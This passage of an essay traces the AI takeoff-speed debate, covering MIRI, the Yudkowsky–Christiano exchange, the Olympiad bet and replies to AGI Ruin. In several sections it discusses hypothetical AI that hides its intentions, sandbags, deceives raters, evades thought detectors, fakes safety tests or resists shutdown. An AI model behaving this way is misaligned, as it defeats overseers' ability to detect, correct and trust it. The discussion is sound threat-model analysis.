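As MIRI withdrew from training, other programmes expanded. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy supported an early round in April 2022 and then recommended another $1,538,000 for the third, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*. It also recommended two grants to MATS totalling about $3.4 million, which Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn independent AI alignment research* lists among related grants. That was nearly as much as MIRI spent in 2018. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains people in machine learning engineering, received about $1 million in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*.

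Open Philanthropy had also paid for MIRI's retraining grants and was still MIRI's largest donor in 2020, when the workshops stopped, so losing this donor was not the reason MIRI lost its place in training. MIRI also had no shortage of applicants, since applications to its summer programme had more than tripled between 2017 and 2018.

Demand for training then rose much further. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that applications to MATS had increased about 20-fold in three years, and that getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. These figures measure how many people wanted to join, not how many MATS trained or what it told them about takeoff. Still, they make it very unlikely that MIRI could have kept its share of newcomers by continuing as it was. To take made-up numbers, if MIRI had kept teaching 150 people a year while everyone else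 went from teaching 150 to 1,350, its share would have fallen from half to a tenth. Much of MIRI's decline as a teacher after 2022 was probably relative in this way. The end of its workshops, however, was an absolute loss, from well over a hundred places a year to none.

The newer programmes also included people who thought as MIRI did. Hubinger was one of the early MATS mentors, and so was John Wentworth, an independent researcher who shares much of MIRI's pessimism about popular approaches to alignment. Someone who joined MATS in 2022 could therefore learn from people with similar views to MIRI's without meeting anyone who worked there. This limits how far the loss of the workshops can explain changes in opinion about alignment. The limit is weaker for opinions about takeoff, because a mentor can think that alignment is extremely hard without expecting AI to advance suddenly.

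MIRI's older writing also continued to bring people into the field. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's work, including his writing on recursive self-improvement, was formative in their decision to join. These researchers had presumably encountered the case for a very fast takeoff before the replies to it. People who arrived through a course were more likely to encounter the arguments in the order the course presented them.

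In the best-known course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, small groups met to discuss weekly readings. Richard Ngo, who later asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's essay, wrote the curriculum. A reading course can introduce both sides of a dispute to far more people than a residential workshop can, but it can only assign what somebody has written. In early 2021, anyone choosing readings on takeoff could use Christiano's essay and AI Impacts' list of arguments, both from 2018. For the fast-takeoff side they had Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, his 2013 report and Bostrom's book. These all predated the 2018 criticisms, so even a fair teacher would have struggled to give the two sides equal treatment.

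People who taught themselves had the same problem. In *On AI Alignment*, a February 2021 post, a self-taught blogger describes changing their mind about takeoff speed. They had thought a takeoff lasting minutes or days was most likely, but after a week of more reading and thinking, they expected it to take about a year, with clear signs beforehand. This did not reassure them. They reasoned that in a fast takeoff people might need to make only a single AI safe, but in a slow one many developers would be building AI at once and all of them would have to use good safety techniques. The post draws on Christiano for what those techniques should be like.

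## The takeoff debate MIRI published in late 2021

Teachers had no fast-takeoff reply to Christiano's essay to assign until November 2021, when MIRI published one as a chat log. Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky had been debating on a Discord server that September. On September 14, Yudkowsky began pasting passages from the essay into the chat and typing his reactions beneath them. He continued from about 5 p.m. until 9:30 p.m., according to the timestamps in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano joined at 10:15 p.m., and the two argued until after midnight.

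Commenting on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky and Christiano, Bensinger called it "the first proper MIRI-response" to the essay. He thought some people had not known that Yudkowsky still expected a hard takeoff, let alone why. Bensinger had said in SoerenMind's thread in 2019 that MIRI's staff still disagreed with Christiano, but that comment apparently had not been enough to keep people informed.

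The format made the reply hard to use. Text colours distinguish the main speakers from bystanders and from remarks added later. The argument continues across several posts, and the speakers often answer a message three or four lines back. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, read the discussion before MIRI published it. He wrote that it branched in many directions and probably needed "a strong distillation step" to become coherent and publishable (Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky). MIRI published the logs anyway, and Scott Alexander wrote a readable summary in April 2022. There are no readership figures to show how many people gave up partway, but one respondent to a survey about the post found it "incredibly confusing" and could not say how Yudkowsky's model differed from Christiano's.

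The tone was another obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that he was tired, had lost a lot of hope and no longer had the energy for calm arguments. MIRI's leaders expressed this mood much more publicly in 2022.

### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

Yudkowsky did not deny that powerful AI would have precursors, but he objected that a similar design need not have a similar effect. He gave two further examples. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced little useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, and none of them flew at a fifth of its speed.

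He also gave an example that does not depend on a missing insight. Suppose an AI wants to do something its operators would stop. If it can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions, they will probably catch it, so it does nothing. Once it is certain that it can hide everything, it acts. Its skill at concealment may have risen smoothly, perhaps over only two hours, but its behaviour changes suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a similar example with numbers. If an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, it should wait a year and meanwhile pretend to be less able than it is, so anyone tracking its progress would see a slowdown just before the leap.

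Christiano answered that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the world-ending system, but more slowly. If one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off instead. He thought developers usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be a really big deal. For example, he considered Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing system, almost useless and expected it to become gradually more useful as people improved it.

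This is a good reply about self-improvement, because a slower process that starts years earlier should finish first. It works less well against the concealment example, where the slightly weaker AI has a reason to wait. Christiano did not address that example in the chat. But the example makes demanding assumptions, namely that the AI already has goals that conflict with its operators' and that nobody can read its plans.

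Alexander sided with Christiano on self-improvement. He thought Yudkowsky's view required AI to help researchers a little, then stop becoming more helpful for a long time, and then become superintelligent. Alexander argued that research ability instead seems to vary by degree. In some laboratories interns do much of the work, although only the professor can solve certain problems, so an AI could presumably do two thirds of AI research before it could do all of it.

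The two sides also returned to the chimpanzee comparison but made little progress. Alexander scaled the roughly seven million years between chimpanzees and humans against 500 million years of animal evolution, and got the equivalent of about one year in the history of AI. He called the comparison very forced. A commenter on LessWrong instead scaled the two million years since *Homo erectus* against the whole history of life and got about twelve days, which Yudkowsky considered a pretty good model of his own thinking. The second answer is about a thirtieth of the first only because the commenter chose different starting points.

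### Which trends matter

The best exchange about trends took place in the comments, with Yudkowsky and Christiano joining partway through. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, plotted how well successive language models had predicted the text in a standard collection called the Penn Treebank. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only a year or two of ordinary progress. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that the score did not show what a model would be able to do. Nobody could have worked out from the numbers beforehand that models would go from largely useless at 0.90 to useful at 0.80.

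Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern that a smooth trend is little help to a forecaster who doesn't know where along it the dangerous abilities begin. He wrote that people could learn this only by watching the same trend on several other planets, which no one has done.

Another commenter offered early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 varied text tasks. As models grew from ten million parameters to ten billion, the average score rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase. Beyond ten billion, it began to rise roughly in proportion to model size, and on some tasks models went from near zero to almost human performance. Lukas Finnveden suggested that the scoring and choice of tasks might explain the faster rise. Scores from 0% to 100% often follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, and contributors may have preferred tasks that small models could not do.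 Many such tasks would then reach the steep part of their curves at about the same model size.

Christiano called Yudkowsky's position "totally bogus". He offered to forecast AI revenue, the jobs AI does or its results on any existing benchmark, and he expected all of them to change gradually. He said that if Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, he should propose a better one. This was fair, and Yudkowsky did not really do it. But Christiano's offer does not solve Gwern's problem either, because someone could forecast AI revenue perfectly and still not know which year's model would be able to seize control.

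The day after the chat, Yudkowsky criticised the essay's economics using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", a fact that people could find out but few have. He argued that Christiano's forecast requires a world with no important secrets about how to build AGI. In that world, all the serious competitors would know the right path and invest in it as soon as it became profitable, so nobody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. He thought the history of technology usually goes differently. A team of about 15 people built AlphaGo while other companies were investing billions in better software, and nobody else with comparable resources was attempting anything like it.

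Christiano had already explained AlphaGo as the result of a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records, and even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AGI was near, which would leave few easy gains. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

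A commenter called Nisan gave a better account of what Christiano's position requires. Under slow takeoff, different companies could still find many secrets worth about a billion dollars each. Slow takeoff only rules out a single secret big enough to take the world straight past 30% annual growth to rebuilding the solar system. Yudkowsky's examples show that medium-sized secrets are common, but the examples are weaker evidence for a secret that big.

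### Growth that regulation holds back

Yudkowsky did not expect Christiano's four-year doubling of world output to happen at all. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone died within a few seconds, and he applied his point about vaccines and bureaucracy to much of the economy. He said the company that ends the world might be able to build a true self-driving car, but regulatory approval would still be a few years away when the world ended. He made the same point about houses. In such an economy, he argued, small improvements are blocked and only inventions clever enough to get around the rules succeed, as Bitcoin did.

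Christiano replied with a list of things AI could help people make, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. Some governments might forbid this, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also thought AI could affect world output without reaching every industry. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10–20% of it.

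Some of this disagreement is about regulation rather than how AI will progress. Someone could believe that AI will improve steadily for decades and still predict a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because they expect regulators to block almost every use of it.

Yudkowsky described how Christiano's prediction might come true. Somebody might use language models on Twitter to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housebuilding. World output could then double in four years, before anyone had built AGI. His response to this scenario was "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES," so Christiano could have won the argument about takeoff without making Yudkowsky any more hopeful.

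Yudkowsky also asked whether the forecast would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that if this meant AI rebuilding the solar system by 2025, his forecast would have been wrong because some important assumptions would have failed. His slow takeoff requires years of rapidly growing investment first. People who come to expect AGI sooner therefore have some reason to expect a faster takeoff, even without a new argument about speed.

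### The search for a prediction

Yudkowsky had written that the sort of person who believed the essay "gets caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano found this frustrating, because GPT-3 was closer to what he had expected than to what he thought Yudkowsky's view implied. Each thought events from 2015 to 2020 supported his own view. Christiano proposed that they settle the matter by making forecasts on any subject Yudkowsky liked.

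Christiano and Yudkowsky started with Codex. Christiano expected its value to climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else but that", and that he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. They also considered machine translation, romantic chatbots and self-driving cars. Yudkowsky suggested events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect that to happen until after humanity had faced the danger of misaligned AI.

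Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement was hard to settle with a bet because both expected existing trends to continue for the time being. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until the world abruptly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would eventually bring about a gradual end. Their forecasts differ most clearly shortly before the end, when winning a bet would be worth little.

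Christiano could accept that their disagreement might have no near-term consequences, but in that case he thought Yudkowsky should stop claiming that his worldview had made great predictions. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano could publish his own forecasts for the next five years without waiting for an opponent to disagree. Christiano preferred to compare their probabilities for the same set of events, though they never put such a set together. In his example, Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If the events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 33% by Yudkowsky's figures and 77% by Christiano's, so that result would favour Christiano by a factor of about 2.4.

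The two debaters had thought hardest about the question, yet they could not name a test they both accepted. Researchers who had moved towards slow takeoff by 2021 were therefore probably persuaded more by arguments, or by the opinions of people around them, than by seeing Yudkowsky's view clearly fail a test.

### The Olympiad bet

The comments produced one numerical disagreement, over how soon AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. Yudkowsky wrote in November 2021 that he would not be surprised if theorem-proving AI made shocking progress in 2023 and met the Olympiad challenge in 2024. Christiano first put the chance at about 1% for 2024, and soon afterwards at less than 4% by the end of 2025. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% after looking at past contests and noticing how often four correct solutions had been enough for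 a gold medal. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad could earn gold under the contest's time limits. A silver or bronze medal, which Christiano considered much more likely, would not count. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Under his definition, the hardest problem was usually the sixth.

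Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "1 bit of epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so a gold would double the odds in favour of his judgement over Christiano's, which equals one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano later agreed that readers need not change their opinions by this much, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

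Before the 2025 contest, Christiano added detailed rules to the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Developers had to choose their system before 15 July and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. They would get no partial credit, and they could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the best one.

OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance on 19 July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that an experimental language model had worked under the same rules as the human contestants. It had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In a statement quoted on Redwood Research's blog, OpenAI emphasised that this was a general language model, not a system built for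 formal mathematics. Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold market resolved to "yes".

In 2022 Christiano planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold. He planned a smaller change if it won in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. The larger change would multiply the odds by about 2.3, which is substantial for a bet on a mathematics contest. But he described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, it had little economic importance, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His argument for slow takeoff applies to technologies on which many competitors are already spending heavily, so a surprise in a neglected field is only weak evidence against it.

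The bet also failed to separate people who expected fast takeoff from people who didn't, because someone could give a probability above 16% just by expecting language models to keep improving steadily. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16% and take Yudkowsky's side, though he guessed that most AI academics would take his own. AI's progress to gold also looks fairly gradual, since Google DeepMind had announced silver-medal performance a year earlier. The result shows that AI got better at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but not that it did so in one jump. By the time the market resolved, one commenter had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

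### Who changed their mind

Yudkowsky doubted that his reply would persuade anyone. He wrote that people found essays like Christiano's comforting and nodded along if he said nothing. If he answered, he said, his words were more concrete and so easier to object to, and three months later there would be another essay. He had tried to teach people to see through such arguments in general, and thought he had failed. Bensinger had blamed lack of time for the missing reply in 2019. Yudkowsky's remarks suggest that he may also have thought a reply would do little good, though he wrote them in 2021 and may have thought differently earlier.

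He seems to have been too pessimistic. Rafael Harth, a LessWrong user, asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky) before and after reading the post. The median of the 35 responses moved from 5 to 7. Metaculus, a forecasting site, had a question about whether takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition. Alexander reports that the forecast stood at 69% and had fallen by about four points after the debate.

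Neither figure is strong evidence about the field. Harth's respondents were volunteers who had read a long post, the third in its series, and then its comments. They had also just heard mostly one side, because Yudkowsky spent over four hours attacking the essay and Christiano then spent most of his time looking for bets. Still, some people who were willing to read the case for fast takeoff found it more convincing than they had expected, which is what one would expect if the view had declined partly because people weren't hearing the case for it.

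Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Christiano's, had predicted that the debate would polarise people. He thought Yudkowsky came across as angry and uncharitable, and that readers who already disliked his views would now like them less. He also thought much of the content repeated the 2008 debate and the 2013 report, and believed Yudkowsky could have written a far more convincing rebuttal with more effort. The survey surprised him, and he took it as evidence that the reply had covered what mattered to readers better than he had thought.

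Tallinn left the most detailed record of a reader's reactions. He pictured Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality". In this picture, an AI may first slide towards the pit as its developers add computing power, and once it goes over the edge it improves itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he was sure that an AI well above John von Neumann's level would go over, but much less sure how far below that level the edge might be or how fast the slide would go. Tallinn argued that the edge could not be extremely sharp, because humans seem to have ended up right beside it.

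Tallinn made some concessions, more about how an AI would behave after it became dangerous than about how quickly it would get there. He had thought that an AI might defeat humanity slowly, to be more certain of winning. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would wait in secret, so people would notice nothing until they all died at once, and Tallinn could find no obvious flaw in this. He accepted that once an AI is hiding its intentions and biding its time, the forecast has "basically come true for practical purposes". But he still wanted a concrete account of how an AI in training would go from plotting openly to hiding its plans.

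Alexander announced the winner as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", meaning that forecasters still thought Christiano was probably right but had moved somewhat towards Yudkowsky. Christiano had also convinced Alexander not to give much weight to the comparison with chimpanzees.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky changed his position much. Christiano called Yudkowsky's models of a sudden leap "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them. But he told Alexander that he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, close to the 30% in his post about the Olympiad bet and the 31% implied by the Metaculus forecast. Alexander had followed the debate since 2008 but had not realised this until he talked to Christiano. Other readers of the 2018 essay may well have thought Christiano was more certain than he was, and anyone who dismissed fast takeoff on his authority went further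 than he did.

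## MIRI's 2022 statements that survival was unlikely, and the replies

On 1 April 2022, about four months after MIRI began publishing its takeoff debate, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. In June he published a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from AGI. Neither post was mainly about takeoff, but other researchers replied to the list in detail over the next few weeks. Their replies show what they thought about sudden gains after reading the pessimistic case from its best-known defender.

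### A strategy announced on April Fools' Day

In the post, an imagined reader asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky half pretends that it is. A MIRI colleague later explained, in a forum comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only this answer and the title were jokes. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to be pessimistic. The person who had asked replied that the confusion was unsurprising, since the post contained jokes about which of its parts were jokes.

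Despite the dramatic title, Yudkowsky's advice was that people should judge their work by how much it improved the log odds of survival, meaning the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Each doubling of the odds adds the same amount to this measure. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% therefore counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. From any given starting point, the project that adds most to the log odds also adds most to the probability, so the measure does not change which project someone should choose. It does change how the work feels to someone who thinks the total chance will stay tiny. In *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a reader explained how this might protect people against despair. People who believe that nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, instead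 of doing whatever has the best chance.

MIRI's pessimism predated the post, and it rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with takeoff. The same colleague recalled a 2014 *Financial Times* report that Soares gave only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate reached double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It fell again when the political situation worsened and he lost confidence in some of the people he had met there. MIRI's staff did not all agree with him or Yudkowsky. In a survey the year before the post, five of its researchers put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

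### Which of the 43 reasons need a sudden gain

On 5 June Yudkowsky (2022) set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, which he called a poorly organised list of rants. He had tried several times to write a better one, and published this rather than nothing. He complained that nobody else had written such a list in the roughly five years he had been busy with other things. He took this as a sign that nobody else could, though he allowed that some people might have understood the problems but been unable to write them up. SoerenMind had drawn a similar conclusion from Yudkowsky's own silence in 2019. Later that month Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that other people had not prioritised such a list because it was mostly rhetoric or teaching. He pointed to a report from his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which he said described at least ten difficulties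 of the same type and severity.

Yudkowsky predicts a sudden gain most directly in point 15. He writes that fast capability gains seem likely, and that they may break many of the conditions that had kept an AI aligned, all at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution, which both sides had argued over since 2018. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, and they still did so reasonably well after the invention of farming, which he places about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise. Contraception and most other technology came in a short burst near the end, too fast for natural selection to respond. Yudkowsky expects readers to object that gradient descent works differently, and replies that evolution is the only observed case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence, so anyone who sets it aside should explain why.

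Apart from this paragraph, *AGI Ruin* contains little direct argument about speed. In point 1, Yudkowsky notes that AlphaZero surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and warns that events will not naturally happen slowly enough for people to react. Some of his other points rely on sudden gains less openly. He argues that good behaviour which developers train into a weak, safe AI must survive a drastic change of conditions when the AI becomes dangerous. The change is drastic only if the AI's abilities increase greatly between one round of training and the next.

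Yudkowsky also argues that the first project to build AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on, though he says he does not advocate this. Like MIRI's 2017 strategy, the argument relies on the first project having a large lead but not on a takeoff that lasts only days, since he imagines rivals catching up after six months or two years.

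Most of the technical argument does not depend on a sudden gain in capability. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on a goal does not give it that goal, and that nobody knows how to check which goal it has. Human raters make systematic mistakes, which the AI will learn, and an AI can also earn a high rating by deceiving or replacing the raters. If developers train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. MIRI had also tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown. These problems could all arise even if an AI took twenty years to go from human level to far above it, though people would have more time to find them.

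The point Yudkowsky considered most important also does not depend on a fast takeoff. He argued that at some level of AI ability a mistake will kill everyone, so developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". A slow takeoff also includes a first critical try, so by his own account most of the danger would remain if he were wrong about speed, although researchers would have more practice before they faced it.

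Readers nevertheless saw takeoff speed as a main point of disagreement. One commenter argued that many alignment researchers did not expect dangerous AI to emerge suddenly from harmless AI, or any project to gain a vast lead, and that they expected smaller disasters to give warning first. According to the commenter, these researchers had not thought much about pivotal acts because a slow takeoff would not require one. Another commenter suggested that people who assumed the same takeoff speed would disagree about little else. That overstates the role of speed, because most of the disagreements Christiano listed were about other things, such as whether people can check an AI's proposals and how far interpretability research can go.

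MIRI's side considered speed important. Yudkowsky's 2022 list passed over the basics in favour of specific technical problems, so it has detailed reasons why alignment might be hard but only a few paragraphs on why AI might advance suddenly. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter list from 2023, covers those basics. Its first reason is that an AGI capable of scientific work would probably far outperform humans immediately or very quickly.

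### The sharp left turn

In June 2022 Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not. Yudkowsky makes the underlying argument in points 21 and 22 of his list. Training corrects an AI when it makes a wrong prediction. Whatever the task, these corrections push the AI towards an accurate picture of the world and good methods for improving that picture. Training does not correct the AI's goals in the same way, because many different goals produce the same behaviour on the training examples. The AI's competence carries over to unfamiliar situations, but the goal behind its good behaviour in training may lead it to act differently there.

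Yudkowsky adds that intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why brains that evolved for other purposes could get people to the Moon, and that alignment has no such core. In 2019, Shah had doubted that intelligence has such a core. In Soares's scenario, an AI begins to generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and psychology, and at the same moment its developers discover that the alignment they trained into it was shallow.

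Someone can accept much of this without expecting a sudden leap. Christiano agreed that an AI learns a good model of the world more robustly than it learns a general habit of being nice. But he thought natural selection was a weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape what they train, and he preferred the comparison with animal breeding. He expected that humans bred to be friendly and open to correction would probably remain so across the range of human behaviour seen today. He thought that if the friendliest and cleverest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not fail until it produced humans with abilities far beyond those of people today.

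Christiano also objected that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a single big transfer from low intelligence to high, because developers can continue training as the AI's abilities gradually increase. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its good behaviour has to extend only slightly further, and people can correct it before the next step. A sudden leap in abilities would require good behaviour to extend the whole way at once. Takeoff speed therefore affects how dangerous the sharp left turn would be, even though the difference between learning facts and learning goals does not depend on speed.

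In April 2026, a LessWrong user called lc restated this objection in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. lc argued that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next model. A commenter replied that the danger might stay near zero for many models and then rise steeply, even if ability increased at a constant rate. Several models in a row might pass every safety test, until one that is only a little better learns to fake the tests and tampers with the training of its successors. Small steps would not help in that case, because tests on the earlier models would not reveal what the next one would do. Yudkowsky had used a similar example in 2021, with an AI that acts only once it is certain it can hide.

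### What Christiano conceded about speed

Christiano listed 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and 27 disagreements, most of which he stated without argument. Several of the agreements would sound like fast takeoff to people outside the field. He thought AI would probably go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years rather than decades, with a real chance of it taking only months. He expected no strong technological obstacle around human level. He also thought AI might go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it over a few years, and that there was a good chance a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

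About six of Christiano's disagreements concern how smoothly AI will reach that point. He called Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp capability gains "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He objected more strongly to the idea of hard thresholds than to Yudkowsky's views on speed in general. He repeated his 2018 argument that AI will gradually get better at self-improvement. He also said Yudkowsky's old prediction that real AI would come from a small group, not a large industry, had failed.

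He also answered the example of the AI that hides its abilities, which he had not addressed in the 2021 chat. He argued that developers constantly train AI systems to do things that look impressive, which strongly selects against systems that hold back, so people will see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design molecular machines. This is a good argument against hidden abilities, at least for tasks on which developers train and test the system. It is weaker against hidden intentions, because an AI could do everything its developers ask, as well as it can, and still be waiting for a chance to take control.

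Christiano's most important point about self-improvement was that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. If AI doubled the speed of both, capabilities would arrive in half the time, but so would the alignment work people had hoped to finish first. He acknowledged that this does not solve the problem, because if humans can't align AI, there is no guarantee that AI can do it for them. The argument also depends on what developers train their systems to do. In the discussion of lc's post four years later, one participant said that AI was far better at software engineering than at the conceptual work alignment needs, because companies can easily check whether code works. Another replied that published results in automated safety research were already stronger than those in automated capabilities research.

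Christiano also criticised how Yudkowsky argued. He thought that most of the arguments behind Yudkowsky's position had never been written down in a form others could examine, and that people with similar views had not engaged very productively with their opponents. He did not know whether Yudkowsky had the energy to do this, so he urged anyone who considered the position important to understand the arguments well enough to write them up. Christiano had suspected in 2018 that he was missing the core arguments for fast takeoff, and in 2022, after many pages of chat logs, he still had not found them in a form he could assess.

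### Eight opinions from DeepMind

DeepMind's alignment team also went through the list, and team member Victoria Krakovna published the results in August 2022 as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight people rated each point anonymously. A team member estimated that month that DeepMind had the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time staff working on alignment, so the eight were a substantial minority.

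They agreed most about the dangers of an AI that already exists. They accepted that human ability is not an upper limit, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training an AI on a goal does not guarantee that it adopts that goal. They disagreed most strongly with Yudkowsky about pivotal acts and the need for a written plan. The claims that divided the team included several related to sudden gains. Some members explained their ratings, and their comments on the most relevant claims are below.

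| Claim in *AGI Ruin* | Ratings in the comments |
|---|---|
| AI will not stop at human level (point 1) | 2 agree |
| Alignment must work on the first critical try (3) | 4 mostly agree |
| High intelligence is a drastic change of conditions (12) | 1 mostly disagrees |
| Many problems appear only above some level of intelligence (13) | 1 mostly agrees, 1 not sure, 1 mostly disagrees |
| Fast gains are likely and may break many safeguards at once (15) | 1 agrees, 2 mostly agree, 1 unclear |
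| Capabilities generalise further than alignment (21) | 1 agrees, 1 mostly agrees |

The comments don't measure how many team members agreed with each point. The team listed points 13, 15 and 21 among the most controversial, but the comments on points 15 and 21 lean towards agreement, so members who disagreed with those two were probably less likely to explain their views than those who agreed.

The comments show more clearly what people meant by agreement. One person agreed that AI would go beyond human level but not that it would do so discontinuously. Another mostly agreed with point 15 but noted that fast gains need not be discontinuous. A third expected both AI development and the world at large to get "very crazy very fast" once AI reached about human level. The person who was unclear about point 15 doubted that fast gains were likely but agreed that they would break safeguards if they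 happened. The person who objected to point 12 said it relied on the sharp left turn, which they did not consider very likely.

Krakovna noted that people often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much danger followed from it, and she thought it would have been better to ask for two separate scores. She also hoped that other organisations would repeat the exercise. A few people asked for the template, but as far as she knew nobody used it. More than a year later, she guessed that the team's opinions were much the same or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement, though she had not asked again.

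The team had also engaged with these arguments outside the survey. Ramana Kumar had written a post in June on whether capabilities generalise more than alignment, and *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collected it with the survey and other work on how AI might cause a catastrophe. (Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum.) One respondent claimed to have often written down the arguments on Yudkowsky's list that they agreed with. At least some people in a leading laboratory therefore knew the pessimistic case well and still disputed the parts about speed. But they were established researchers, so their replies cannot show whether newer people had rejected the view or never encountered it.

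### Discouraged readers

Yudkowsky's tone may have hurt the fast-takeoff view by driving away people who accepted his conclusion and giving everyone else an excuse to ignore his argument. Some readers of "Death with Dignity" did report feeling discouraged. One wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health, though they noticed that other people seemed to cope fine. Another said that trying to help humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, and that they would not fight nearly as hard for that goal.

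Neither of these readers said they were leaving the field. However, someone who gave up on AI safety after reading the post would have had little reason to come back and say so. The comments show that the post distressed some readers, but not how many changed careers because of it.

Yudkowsky's low opinion of other researchers may have discouraged readers as much as his forecast did. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that the field was not making real progress and could not recognise progress if it occurred. He also found it hard to hope for real alignment work from people who had waited for someone else to persuade them that the problem was difficult. One critic told him that most readers, perhaps all except well-known figures such as Christiano, would conclude that they should keep quiet even if they believed they had a solution. Another reader called this "unfortunately, true".

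Another reader described avoiding the subject of pivotal acts, partly for fear of giving dangerous people ideas. They had also assumed that people better at mathematics and philosophy were already considering it in private, and MIRI's closed research would have made that easy to believe. This kind of deference matters to the takeoff debate because a view needs defenders besides the person who started it, and someone who feels unqualified to contribute may believe in fast takeoff for years without arguing for it.

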